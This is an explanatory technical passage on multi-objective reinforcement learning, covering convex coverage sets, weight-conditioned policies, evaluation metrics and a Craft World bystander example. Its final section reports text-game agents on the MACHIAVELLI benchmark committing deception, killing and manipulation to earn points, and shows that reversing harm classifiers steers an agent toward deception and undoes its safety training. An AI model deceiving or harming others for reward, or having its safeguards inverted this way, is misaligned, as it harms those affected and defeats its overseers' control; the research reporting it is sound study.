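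With B in the set, the envelope bends at two new coefficients, 1/90 and 1. For each, the algorithm computes the highest score an unknown policy could have without contradicting the earlier solves. At a coefficient of 1, a policy with the return pair (−25.73, −25) would be consistent with those solves and would beat B and C by 7.27 points. At 1/90, an unknown policy could gain at most 0.88 points, so the algorithm tries 1 first. The solver finds nothing better than −58 at 1 and nothing better than −25.37 at 1/90. No untested bends remain, so the algorithm stops.

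| Solve | Coefficient | Best score known before | Score found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | −24 | A |
| 2 | all weight on the neighbour | none | (C's bystander return is −25) | C |
| 3 | 9/98 | −35.30 | −28.03 | B |
| 4 | 1 | −58 | −58 | nothing new |
| 5 | 1/90 | −25.37 | −25.37 | nothing new |

Finding the policies takes three solves, and checking the ties between them takes two more, for a total of five. With two objectives and $n$ policies on the envelope, the total is $2n - 1$. Roijers (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning*, reports that the number of solves grows in proportion to the size of the CCS for two or three objectives. A sweep in steps of 0.01 up to 7, like the one Alamdari and colleagues ran for agents acting in turn, would take 700 solves and would still only place the lower switch between 0.01 and 0.02.

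The algorithm is also useful if time runs out. After the third solve, no missing policy could beat the set by more than 7.27 points at any coefficient. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek found that accepting even a small error could make the computation orders of magnitude faster.

Giving each bystander a separate weight adds an objective for each one, and Optimistic Linear Support works best with few objectives. For many objectives, Roijers found it faster to break the problem into smaller multi-objective problems and solve those. Optimistic Linear Support scales better to large environments, though, and it can use any solver for single-reward problems, so it improves as those solvers do.

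### Why the search can stop

At least for two objectives, the proof that no policy is missing is short. Suppose an unknown policy D scored higher than B at some coefficient between 1/90 and 1. Both scores are straight lines as the coefficient varies, so D must also beat B at 1/90 or at 1. But the solver ran at both coefficients and found nothing better than B. The same argument works for A between 0 and 1/90, and for C above 1.

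The largest possible improvement always lies at a corner weight, where the envelope bends. This result comes from Hsien-Te Cheng's 1988 thesis on partially observable problems, in which an agent can't see the full state of its environment. Roijers and colleagues explain in their survey how these problems relate to multi-objective ones. Suppose only one of the objectives is real and the agent will never find out which. The weight on the bystander, scaled so that the weights add up to 1, then works like the probability that the bystander's welfare is the real objective.

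The search also has to end. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves this for a related algorithm, GPI-LS, which never tests the same corner weight twice. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. That number can be enormous, but it is finite, so the policies can produce only finitely many corner weights. In the worst case, the algorithm tests all of them and then stops with a complete CCS.

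### When the solver makes mistakes

All of this assumes that each solve returns an optimal policy. Roijers shows that if the solver falls short by at most a known amount ε, then for every weight the finished set contains a policy within ε of the best. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for errors measured as ratios. For example, if the solver always comes within a factor of 1.1 of the optimum and the search adds a tolerance of 5%, the set is within a factor of 1.155.

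Training a neural network by trial and error usually has no such bound. Suppose that training at 9/98, the only tie found so far, gets stuck and returns A again. The algorithm finds no improvement there, so it stops after three solves with A and C. An owner who sets the coefficient to 0.05 then gets A, which strands the neighbour, although B would have scored 3.5 points more. The learner would keep the key at every coefficient below 9/98, which is about eight times the correct threshold. The owner could not tell from the result that a better policy was missing.

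Smaller errors shift the weights at which the best policy changes. If the learner wastes one step while returning the key, B's return pair becomes (−26, −33), and the tie with A moves from 1/90 to 1/45. This kind of error is more likely to be corrected, because the algorithm will run the solver at the new tie and may find the version of B without the wasted step. Repeating runs at the important ties would also help, but would reduce the saving.

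*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies a deep learning version of the method to electricity networks. The algorithm trains at the extreme weights first, then at the corner weights in order of possible improvement, and saves a model whenever its return vector improves the set. The procedure is the same as in Craft World, but the proof of completeness applies only if every training run reaches the optimum.

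The other difficulty is the amount of computation, since every solve is a separate training run. Roijers made the computation much faster in partially observable problems by reusing policies and values from earlier solves.

### Walking along the front

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, avoid most of the repeated solving. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning environment.) They solve the problem once, for an arbitrary positive weight, and then move from one optimal policy to the next.

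If policies may randomise, the return pairs they can achieve fill a convex shape with straight edges and vertices. Each vertex belongs to a deterministic policy. Li and colleagues prove that the policies at two neighbouring vertices almost always choose the same action in every state except one. Roughly, as the weight changes, the best action flips in one state at a time, because two states would flip at exactly the same weight only by coincidence. The proof uses the fact that mixing two policies that differ in one state traces a straight line between their return pairs, while mixing policies that differ in more states almost always traces a curve, which can't be an edge.

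A and B illustrate the idea informally. The learner can follow the same rule in both until it reaches the storage point near the exit carrying the key, where it either drops the key or walks on. The theorem requires an environment that could start in any state, but Craft World always starts the same way.

At each vertex, the method does the following:

1. It evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from the current one in a single state.
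2. It discards those that another of these candidates dominates.
3. It works out which edges and faces around the current vertex belong to the Pareto front, and adds the policies at their other ends to the list of vertices to visit.

The walk reaches every vertex on the front because the vertices are connected. With 8 states and 7 actions there are 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each has only 48 neighbours, one for each alternative action in each state. Evaluating 48 policies usually takes much less computation than one might expect, because evaluating a policy is far less work than finding an optimal one.

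Joining neighbouring vertices with straight lines gives the whole front when there are two objectives. With three objectives, such as a task and two bystanders, the front is a surface, and the vertices alone don't show which of the possible edges and faces belong to it. Optimistic Linear Support finds only the vertices, while the method of Li and colleagues also finds the surface.

In tests by Li and colleagues, the running time of Optimistic Linear Support rose sharply with small increases in the number of states and actions, while the new method's running time stayed manageable. But the test environments had only five or eight states, and the new method needs a complete model of how the environment responds to each action. They leave unknown environments to future work. For a robot that sees through a camera, even listing the neighbours of one policy would be infeasible. Optimistic Linear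 Support can at least use whatever training method is available for such a problem.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a counterpart for systems that run indefinitely and are judged by their average cost per step. The policies at neighbouring vertices again differ in exactly one state, and an agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. Luo and Pappas also give a formula for the probability to use, which depends on how often each policy visits the state, so an even chance doesn't generally produce the midpoint of the edge.

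Luo and Pappas use the example of a sensor that reports to a distant receiver. Sending more often makes the receiver's estimates more accurate but uses more energy. For any penalty per transmission, the best policy is to wait a set time after the last successful update, then keep sending until a message gets through. Neighbouring vertices correspond to neighbouring waiting times, so Luo and Pappas could trace the whole front without solving any optimisation problems, but few environments have this structure.

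### Equal weights and unequal effects

A coverage set also avoids some of the trouble with units. Li and colleagues note that an objective with a much larger scale than the others may dominate the sum even when its weight is small, and the designer may have to adjust the weights several times. Changing the units still shifts the weights at which the best policy switches, but the policies in the set stay the same.

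Suppose the owner of the Craft World learner has a slider for the neighbour's share of the total weight, running from 0 to 1. The share is α/(1 + α), so the switches are at 1/91 and 1/2. If a designer then records the neighbour's rewards in units a tenth of the size, every number becomes ten times larger and the slider behaves quite differently:

| Policy | Share of the slider, original units | Share of the slider, smaller units |
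|---|---|---|
| A, keeps the key | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| B, returns the key | 48.9% | 9.0% |
| C, waits its turn | 50.0% | 90.9% |

The middle of the slider looks like equal concern in both versions. In the original units, B and C tie there, but in the smaller units it is far inside the range where the learner waits. Someone who tried ten evenly spaced settings, from 0.05 to 0.95, would see B five times and C five times in the original units, but B once and C nine times in the smaller units. They would not see A in either version, and might conclude that the learner always makes the key available.

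Large changes in the weight can also leave the best policy unchanged. In Craft World, B is the best policy for coefficients from 1/90 to 1, a ninetyfold range. In one version of the sensor problem, Luo and Pappas found one policy that was optimal for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1. The penalty could rise by more than 60% without changing behaviour, so trying many weights in that range would waste computing time.

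For these reasons, it is usually better to show people the policies than the weights. The owner of the learner could choose from three short descriptions, each with its return pair, without seeing the weights. The descriptions would mean the same in any units. The list would still apply only to the environment it came from, and Roijers and colleagues note that even the starting position can affect which policies belong in the set. If the neighbour began next to the exit, the owner might need a different list.

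## Training one policy that takes the weight as an input

Three short descriptions are enough for Craft World, but a larger problem can have hundreds of policies worth keeping. For a simulated two-legged robot that trades walking speed against energy use, an earlier method stored 263 policies as separate neural networks, with 2.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in total. *PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) replaced them with one network of 340,000 parameters, which takes the weight as an input alongside the state.

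A weight-conditioned policy is a network that takes the weight as an input, so its owner can change its behaviour without retraining it. According to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026), the best policies for similar weights often share some structure, so training them separately means learning similar behaviour twice. In Craft World, the policies that keep the key (A) and return it (B) differ only near the exit, but if they are trained separately, each has to learn from scratch where the wood, the hammer and the factory are.

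### The training loop

*In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to several objectives. PPO trains a policy network, which chooses actions, together with a critic network, which predicts the return from the current state. In the multi-objective version, both networks take the weights as input, and the critic predicts a separate return for each objective.

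Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, draw random weights **w** that add up to 1.
2. Run the policy with those weights as an input, and record the reward vector at every step.
3. For each objective, compare the return that followed an action with the critic's prediction. The difference is the action's advantage, and together the differences form a vector **A**.
4. Multiply each advantage by its weight and add the results to get **w** · **A**.
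5. Adjust the policy so that, under those weights, actions with a positive total become more likely and actions with a negative total less likely. Adjust the critic so that its predictions improve.

PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. The update maximises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}_t),\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}_t)\right)\right]$$

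where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had probability 0.5, the update gains nothing by raising it above 0.6. The only change from ordinary PPO is that **w** · **A** replaces a single advantage.

Suppose that early in training the Craft World learner reaches the storage point near the exit with the key, and drops it half the time whatever the weights. The critic then predicts the average of A and B for the whole episode, which is (−24.5, −78). Dropping the key gives (−25, −33), so its advantage is (−0.5, 45). With equal weights, the weighted sum of the two advantages is 22.25, and the update makes dropping the key more likely. With weights of 0.995 on the task and 0.005 on the neighbour, the sum is −0.27, and the update makes dropping the key less likely.

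These two updates push the network in opposite directions, but it can learn from both because the weights are part of its input. Without that input, it could only learn one policy for all weights. If the weights were drawn uniformly, that would be the best policy for the average weights, 0.5 and 0.5, where returning the key ties with waiting (C).

The way the algorithm draws weights also matters. A is the best policy only when the neighbour's share of the total weight is below 1/91. If the algorithm drew shares evenly, about 11 in every 1,000 episodes would have a share that low. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, draw weights for walking robots from a distribution that favours the extremes, which in Craft World would raise the number to about 67. Nobody may want the learner to keep the key, but a desirable policy that was best only in a narrow range of weights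 would also get few training episodes.

After training, the owner enters the weights and can change them during an episode. The input can also describe non-linear preferences, as in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026).

### Scoring a whole range of policies

A researcher who wants to compare two weight-conditioned policies has to judge their behaviour over many weights at once. The most common score is hypervolume. The researcher runs the policy at many weights, keeps the return vectors that no other dominates, and picks a reference point **r** that is worse than all of them. The hypervolume is the size of the region between the reference point and those return vectors:

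$$\text{HV}(F;\mathbf{r}) = \text{Vol}\left(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v}\in F}\,[\mathbf{r},\mathbf{v}]\right)$$

Here $F$ is the set of return vectors, and $[\mathbf{r},\mathbf{v}]$ is the box with $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ at opposite corners. With two objectives, the boxes are rectangles, and overlapping parts count once. For Craft World with a reference point of (−40, −130), the three policies have a hypervolume of 1,518. The hypervolume falls to 1,511 without A, 1,462 without C and 798 without B.

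Expected utility averages the weighted score over random weights:

$$\text{EU}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in F}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\right]$$

If every split of the weight is equally likely, the three Craft World policies have an expected utility of −27.0. A learner that ignored the weights would get −29.0 if it always returned the key and −73.5 if it always kept it. The expected utility formula assumes that the agent uses the best policy in the set for each weight. Huang and colleagues use a stricter measure, the average of the scores that the agent actually earns under each weight. Hypervolume can be high even when the weights produce the wrong policies, because it doesn't depend on which weight produced which policy.

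### What earlier methods added

Most of the early work used Q-learning. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. In the multi-objective version, $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ is a vector with one entry per objective. The simplest training target is the reward vector just received plus the discounted Q-vector of the best next action, chosen using the same weights $\mathbf{w}$.

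This wastes some of what the agent has already learned. Suppose training gets stuck on A at a coefficient of 0.05. If the learner has already found B at a coefficient of 0.5, it has the better policy but cannot use it at 0.05. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) fixes this with what it calls the envelope update, which searches over other weights as well as actions:

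$$(a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}')$$

The training target is then $\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*)$. The learner still scores candidates with the current weights **w**, but the candidates can come from training under any weights **w**′. At a coefficient of 0.05, the learner would compare A's score of −30.15 with B's −26.65 and switch to B.

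Generalized policy improvement applies a similar idea to a stored set of policies. In each state, the agent looks up the Q-vectors of every stored policy and takes the action with the highest weighted value:

$$\pi(s;\mathbf{w}) = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{i}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

If the Q-vectors are accurate, the result is at least as good as every policy in the set, and can be better because the learner can follow one policy for part of an episode and another for the rest. Suppose the learner has stored only A and C, and the coefficient is 0.05. A scores higher than C at the start, so the learner sets off to make its box. At the storage point near the exit, C's Q-vectors show that dropping the key loses one point and saves the neighbour 90, a net gain of 0.05 × 90 − 1 = 3.5. The learner drops the key, and so behaves like B without having trained on B. This requires C's estimates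 to be good in a situation that C never reaches, because C lets the neighbour go first.

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* also uses this trick to decide what to train next. Its algorithm, GPI-LS, estimates how much the combined policy would gain over the stored ones at each corner weight, then trains at the weight with the largest gain. But computation still grows with the number of policies needed. Zhao, Che and colleagues (2026) report in *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* that GPI-LS hit a 100-hour time limit on a task with nine objectives.

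PD-MORL, the method behind the 340,000-parameter network, made two main changes to how the network learns. The first handles objectives on very different scales. Basaklar and colleagues give an example in which energy efficiency has a weight of 0.9 and a second objective has a weight of 0.1. One action has a Q-vector of (0.9, 1) and another has (0.1, 10). Their weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, so the agent would choose the second action even though the weights seem to favour efficiency. PD-MORL multiplies each sum by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the Q-vector, which gives 0.68 and 0.13, so the agent would choose the first action instead.

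The cosine probably helps if the weights only express which objective matters more, because the user then wanted the first action. If the weights are exchange rates, like the caring coefficient, the second action is correct and the cosine introduces an error. The product also misranks actions when all returns are negative, as in Craft World, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. At equal weights, it would score keeping the key at 61 and returning it at 29, so a designer would have to shift the returns above zero first.

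PD-MORL also reuses each recorded step with several randomly drawn weights. A robot that runs fast tends to fall early, so episodes that favour speed are short and leave little data. Reusing steps under other weights evens this out. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a version that instead relabels each episode with the trade-off the agent achieved. If a hopping robot falls within a few dozen steps whatever the weights, its episodes all get similar labels, and the critic trains on a narrow cluster of weights. Randomly drawn weights avoid this problem.

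On a fruit-picking benchmark with seven nested choices, PD-MORL's hypervolume was 78% larger than the envelope method's. Compared with the method that stored 263 policies, its hypervolume was 12% larger on the two-legged robot but 7% smaller on a hopping robot. Later work moved towards PPO, partly because Terekhov and Gulcehre found that their version of PPO, which required only small changes to the network, was more robust than envelope Q-learning on hypervolume and expected utility.

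### Adjustable robots in 2026

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, tested whether an adjustable policy performs worse than fixed-weight ones, using a humanoid robot with two tasks. When walking, it traded longer strides against staying on course after a push. When getting up from the floor, it traded energy use against withstanding pushes. The policy has five sub-networks, and the weights determine how much each contributes. Training took place in 4,096 parallel simulations on a single graphics card. The table shows the results for getting up:

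| Weights (energy saving, stability) | Average energy used | Trials in which the robot withstood strong pushes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 463 J | 62% |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 481 J | 68% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 518 J | 76% |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 583 J | 92% |
| (0, 1) | 666 J | 97% |
| Earlier method with no adjustable weights | 550 J | 69% |

At equal weights, the adjustable policy used less energy than the earlier method and fell less often. The two methods also differed in other ways, so Li, Wang and colleagues trained separate policies with their own method at fixed weights to isolate the effect of adjustable weights. They describe the adjustable policy's performance as comparable to that of the fixed-weight policies, but do not say how large the differences were. This is encouraging evidence that, with two objectives, making the weights adjustable need not reduce performance much, although it does not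 rule out a small loss.

The owner of this robot cannot adjust everything. The policy learns from the advantage

$$A^{\mathbf{w}} = w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2 + A_{\text{task}}$$

where the last term covers the basic task, such as standing up, and always has a weight of 1. A designer could protect a bystander in the same way, with a fixed term for serious harm and an adjustable one for minor inconvenience. That would combine a weight fixed before training with one chosen afterwards.

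PCHC applies the weights to the advantages, as multi-objective PPO does, but an algorithm can also apply them earlier or later. Huang and colleagues compared three versions. The first combines the rewards before they reach the critic. The second keeps a critic for each objective and combines the advantages. The third also clips each objective separately, then combines the results. They trained humanoid robots in two simulators, with five adjustable features of walking style, such as arm swing and step width. They ran each version three times in each simulator, for 1.2 billion steps per run.

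| What the weights combine | Hypervolume, ProtoMotions | Expected utility, ProtoMotions | Hypervolume, MimicKit | Expected utility, MimicKit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.316 | 0.763 | 0.238 | 0.769 |
| Advantages | 0.109 | 0.568 | 0.298 | 0.776 |
| Clipped objectives | 0.103 | 0.572 | 0.290 | 0.771 |

Combining the rewards was far better in ProtoMotions but had the lowest hypervolume in MimicKit. If the critics were perfect, the first two versions would compute the same number, because the weighted sum of the advantages is the advantage of the weighted reward. The threefold gap in hypervolume must therefore come from errors in the critics or details of the implementation, and a designer can't assume that the ranking will carry over to a new robot. In both simulators, raising the weight on one feature disturbed the others more when the rewards were combined first than when the advantages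 were combined, by a factor of about 2.6 in ProtoMotions and 1.15 in MimicKit.

### New weights and new objectives

A policy may also meet weights, or even objectives, that were missing from its training. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed from methods that prepare an agent for any reward function at all. Their algorithm, MORL-FB, separates knowledge of the environment from knowledge of the reward:

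$$Q(s,a,\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{B}(s,a)\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a))\right]$$

**F** and **B** are two networks that together estimate how often the agent will reach each situation in the future. The policy takes as input a vector **z**, which summarises the weighted reward and determines the policy's behaviour. To use new weights, the algorithm computes a new **z** by averaging over recorded experience, which requires no training. During training, it computes **z** from small random samples of that experience, each giving a slightly different **z**, so the agent practises on many variations of the reward.

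Chen and colleagues tested MORL-FB on six simulated robot tasks with two to five objectives, using 3 million steps and five random seeds per task. Its hypervolume and expected utility were the best or close to the best on all six, and it beat each rival on more than half of the weights. In a harder test, they trained the methods only on equal weighting and on vectors that put all the weight on one objective, so a task with two objectives had three vectors. PD-MORL and another leading method got noticeably worse, while MORL-FB lost very little.

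Chen and colleagues also trained a hopping robot on two objectives and then added others, such as jump height, without retraining. With MORL-FB, an owner could therefore define a new reward for protecting a bystander after training, even if the original reward vector didn't include one, and compute **z** for it. But the recorded experience would have to include situations that affect the bystander, and the experiment's objectives concerned only the robot's own movement. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs better exploration in complex environments and in those where rewards are rare.

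Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained on recordings alone. Their data consisted of 1.8 million demonstrations from six simulated robot tasks, each labelled with weights. The model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a sequence of states and actions that suits the requested weights. Training has three stages:

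1. The model learns from a large and uneven collection of recordings.
2. It continues on the best recordings, meaning those on or near the Pareto front of the data.
3. It adapts to new weights or a new robot with a small amount of extra data.

After the second stage, the model had a larger hypervolume than MODULI, the previous best method, in 11 of 12 tests on high-quality data with some weights missing. The gains were mostly small, with a median of 0.98% over a wider set of 36 comparisons. The benefits were clearer for weights the model had never seen. On all six tasks, it did better on these than a new model did after 1,000 training updates on them. Yang, Sun and colleagues also let users write requests such as "run economically", but produced the training phrases from fixed templates. Removing the text made little difference on most tasks, while removing the numerical weights lowered hypervolume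 on all of them.

Learning from recordings could be useful where a robot's trial and error would endanger people. The recordings would still need to include enough encounters with bystanders, with a score for how each bystander fared.

### The cost of covering every weight

A weight-conditioned network needs more capacity than a policy for one weight. The 263 stored policies for the two-legged robot had about 10,600 parameters each, so PD-MORL's single network was about an eighth of the size of the whole set but 32 times the size of one policy. Some of that difference probably comes from the use of different algorithms. Still, an owner who is certain of the weight would be storing many parameters for behaviour that will never be needed.

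The amount of training time needed is harder to determine. Chen and colleagues trained MORL-FB to cover all the weights in the same 3 million steps they gave an expert policy trained for one weight. PD-MORL first needs training runs with fixed weights, one for each objective and one for equal weights, to learn how weights relate to returns. On the hopping robot, the equal-weights run did worse on both objectives than either of the other runs. Basaklar and colleagues suggest that such poor starting points explain PD-MORL's weak result on that robot.

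One network can also suffer from interference, when an update that improves behaviour for some weights makes it worse for others. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to keep storing separate policies. Their method trains a policy on a single objective, then moves it along the Pareto front. To do this, the method improves the policy on all the other objectives for a few episodes, then on all objectives together, saving good policies along the way. Because each policy starts from the last, the method avoids most of the repeated learning that separate runs require.

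On a simulated moon landing with four objectives, this produced nearly three times the hypervolume of the envelope method with slightly fewer training steps. On a fruit-picking task with six objectives, the hypervolume was 37% larger with less than a seventh of the steps. But the envelope method dates from 2019, and MORL-FB beat several methods that store separate policies, including GPI-LS, so it is too early to say that one network is always better than a set of separate policies.

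None of these 2026 experiments measured harm to anyone. The humanoid robots had to withstand pushes but did not have to avoid pushing others, and the other robot tasks mostly involved speed, energy and style of movement. Huang and colleagues ran a small driving test with nine objectives, but the ones they name, such as speed, lane keeping and route completion, do not include the welfare of other road users. The truck policies in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* come closer to measuring such harm because safety is one of their objectives, but a safety score can reflect danger to the truck as well as to others.

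Avoiding harm to a bystander may also be harder to learn than a style of walking. A robot can lengthen its stride slightly when the weight changes slightly, but the Craft World learner either returns the key or keeps it, and the best choice changes at a single weight. Because a neural network's output usually changes gradually with its input, the policy might return the key in some episodes and keep it in others near that weight. The neighbour could then be stranded even at a weight high enough that returning the key is the best choice.

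## Adjustable trade-offs in language models and the agents built on them

A grid-world learner trains in seconds, so developers can retrain it for every weight. A language model, which writes text one word or word fragment (a token) at a time, needs far more computing time. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters at five different weights in *Rewards-in-Context*, and the runs took 1,477 hours on graphics processors. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) discusses the argument that learning a whole set of policies may be impractical for very large models. Developers can instead train a few times, or only once, and adjust the trade-off when someone uses the model.

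### Steering a finished agent through text games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adjusted agents after training. It used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. Each scene describes a situation and lists the available actions, and the agent picks one. Its score is the percentage of the game's points that it earns by reaching goals in the story.

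The benchmark also has labels for what the agent does to get those points:

- Ethical violations include deception, killing, stealing, spying and manipulation. An agent's total is the number of violations it commits in a game. The benchmark has thirteen types, and Mujtaba and colleagues used the ten most frequent.
- Power-seeking covers the agent's physical impact, its money, its social influence and its effect on characters' well-being.
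- Disutility is the number of scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off.

Disutility is the closest of these to bystander welfare, but it is crude because it counts scenes regardless of severity, so a stolen coin adds as much as a burnt village.

For each game, Mujtaba and colleagues trained a small agent for 50,000 steps to maximise points. It used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and Q-learning to estimate the value of each action. They also used scenes from other games to train a classifier for each type of harm. The deception classifier, for example, estimates how likely an action in a given scene is to involve deception.

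The classifiers caught about 90% of true cases on average, but raised many false alarms. Judging from their scores for killing, only about one in nine actions flagged as killing actually involved killing. The method only compares the actions available in a scene, so a false alarm matters mainly when it makes a better action look worse than the others.

At each step, the method converts the agent's value estimates into probabilities. It converts the classifier's scores into a second set of probabilities, which favours the actions that look least harmful, and then mixes the two:

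$$\pi(a) = (1-m)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + m\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

Mujtaba and colleagues call the mixing parameter α, but *m* avoids confusion with the caring coefficient. At *m* = 0 the agent acts as it learned to, and at *m* = 1 only the classifier matters. Suppose an agent meets a guard, and its owner wants less killing. With invented numbers, the mixture might look like this:

| Action | Agent | Killing classifier | *m* = 0.2 | *m* = 0.5 |
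|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Lie to the guard | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Walk away | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The mixture is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide whether the agent or the classifier chooses the action, so *m* works differently from an exchange rate such as the caring coefficient. At *m* = 0.5, the agent still kills the guard with at least half its original probability, however certain the classifier is. The classifier also evaluates one scene at a time, so it cannot allow a small harm now to prevent a larger one later.

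In the example, less killing means more lying. Mujtaba and colleagues found a similar pattern in the games, where deception and spying tended to rise as killing and physical harm fell. They suggest this is because the games often offer a milder violation as the alternative to a serious one.

### Results on ten games

Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, mainly for their coverage of the ten violations: *Avatar of the Wolf*, *Battlemage*, *I-Cyborg*, *Metahuman Inc.*, *A Midsummer Night's Choice*, *Mysteries of Baroque*, *Slammed*, *Trials of the Thief-Taker*, *Undercover Agent* and *Werewolves: Haven Rising*. Each agent played each game ten times.

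They compared the shaped agents with several others. One learned with an "artificial conscience" from Pan and colleagues, which lowers the value of an action during training if a classifier predicts too much harm. Two were copies of LLaMA 2 7B, a 2023 language model, one instructed to collect points and the other to behave like a good and moral person. Another, an oracle, used the benchmark's own labels to avoid violations.

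In the table, a player who chooses at random scores 100 on every type of harm. Each shaped agent targeted one type of harm, and the first two columns average over these agents. The last two columns come from the agents that targeted disutility and deception.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Disutility | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 176.6 | 141.8 |
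| Shaped, *m* = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 117.9 | 92.5 |
| Shaped, *m* = 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 106.9 | 84.5 |
| Shaped, *m* = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 102.5 | 78.9 |
| Shaped, *m* = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 70.6 |
| Shaped, *m* = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 64.6 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 | 98.4 |
| LLaMA, told to collect points | 12.8 | 103.6 | 97.9 | 107.4 |
| LLaMA, told to be good | 12.4 | 97.0 | 100.6 | 108.0 |
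| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | 66.4 | 33.8 |

At *m* = 0.5, shaping cut the agent's violations by 62 points, but only to the level of random play. The agent also lost nearly half its game points. At *m* = 1, it earned no more points than a random player.

The agent trained with the artificial conscience committed about as many violations as the shaped agents at *m* = 0.2, but earned 27.7 points to their 19.2. The shaped agents kept less than half of its lead over random play. A likely reason is that an agent penalized during training can learn a different route to the same goal, whereas shaping interrupts a route the agent has already learned. At *m* = 0.2, an agent has about a 1% chance of getting through 20 steps without the classifier choosing any of them.

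Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the classifiers to steer agents towards violations. At *m* = 0.2, these agents scored 107.8 in total, barely above the 106.0 of agents steered away from violations. Both scores were far below the original 162.1, so most of the improvement can't have come from the classifiers' advice. More likely, the interruptions made the agents worse at games that often reward wrongdoing.

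The advice had a much clearer effect on the specific harm an agent targeted. At *m* = 0.8, deception was 70.6 when the classifier discouraged it and 158.8 when the classifier encouraged it. Even at *m* = 0.2, discouraging deception brought it below the level of the agent with the artificial conscience. Shaping therefore gives an owner control over one type of harm, but it gives up more points than training did to reduce total violations. The artificial conscience is only one trained trade-off, so the experiment can't show how far shaping falls short of training along the rest of the front.

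The same control can undo earlier safety training. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent that had the artificial conscience towards deception, its score rose from 98.4 to 162.1, above the score of the agent trained only for points.

The shaping method was not applied to the LLaMA agents. It needs a probability for every available action, which is easy to get when a game lists the choices. An agent that writes its own emails or computer commands has no such list, so a developer would first have to generate candidate actions for the classifiers to compare.

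### Averaging parameters

Chatbot developers had already tried other ways to delay choosing the weight until after training. They commonly train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If developers use one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, each answer gets two scores.

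Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a model for each reward, starting from the same pre-trained model. To get a trade-off between them, they averaged the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2$$

The owner can choose new weights in seconds, and the resulting single model runs as fast as either copy. The method's success is surprising because a network's output is not a simple function of its parameters. The method depends on both copies staying fairly close to their common starting point.

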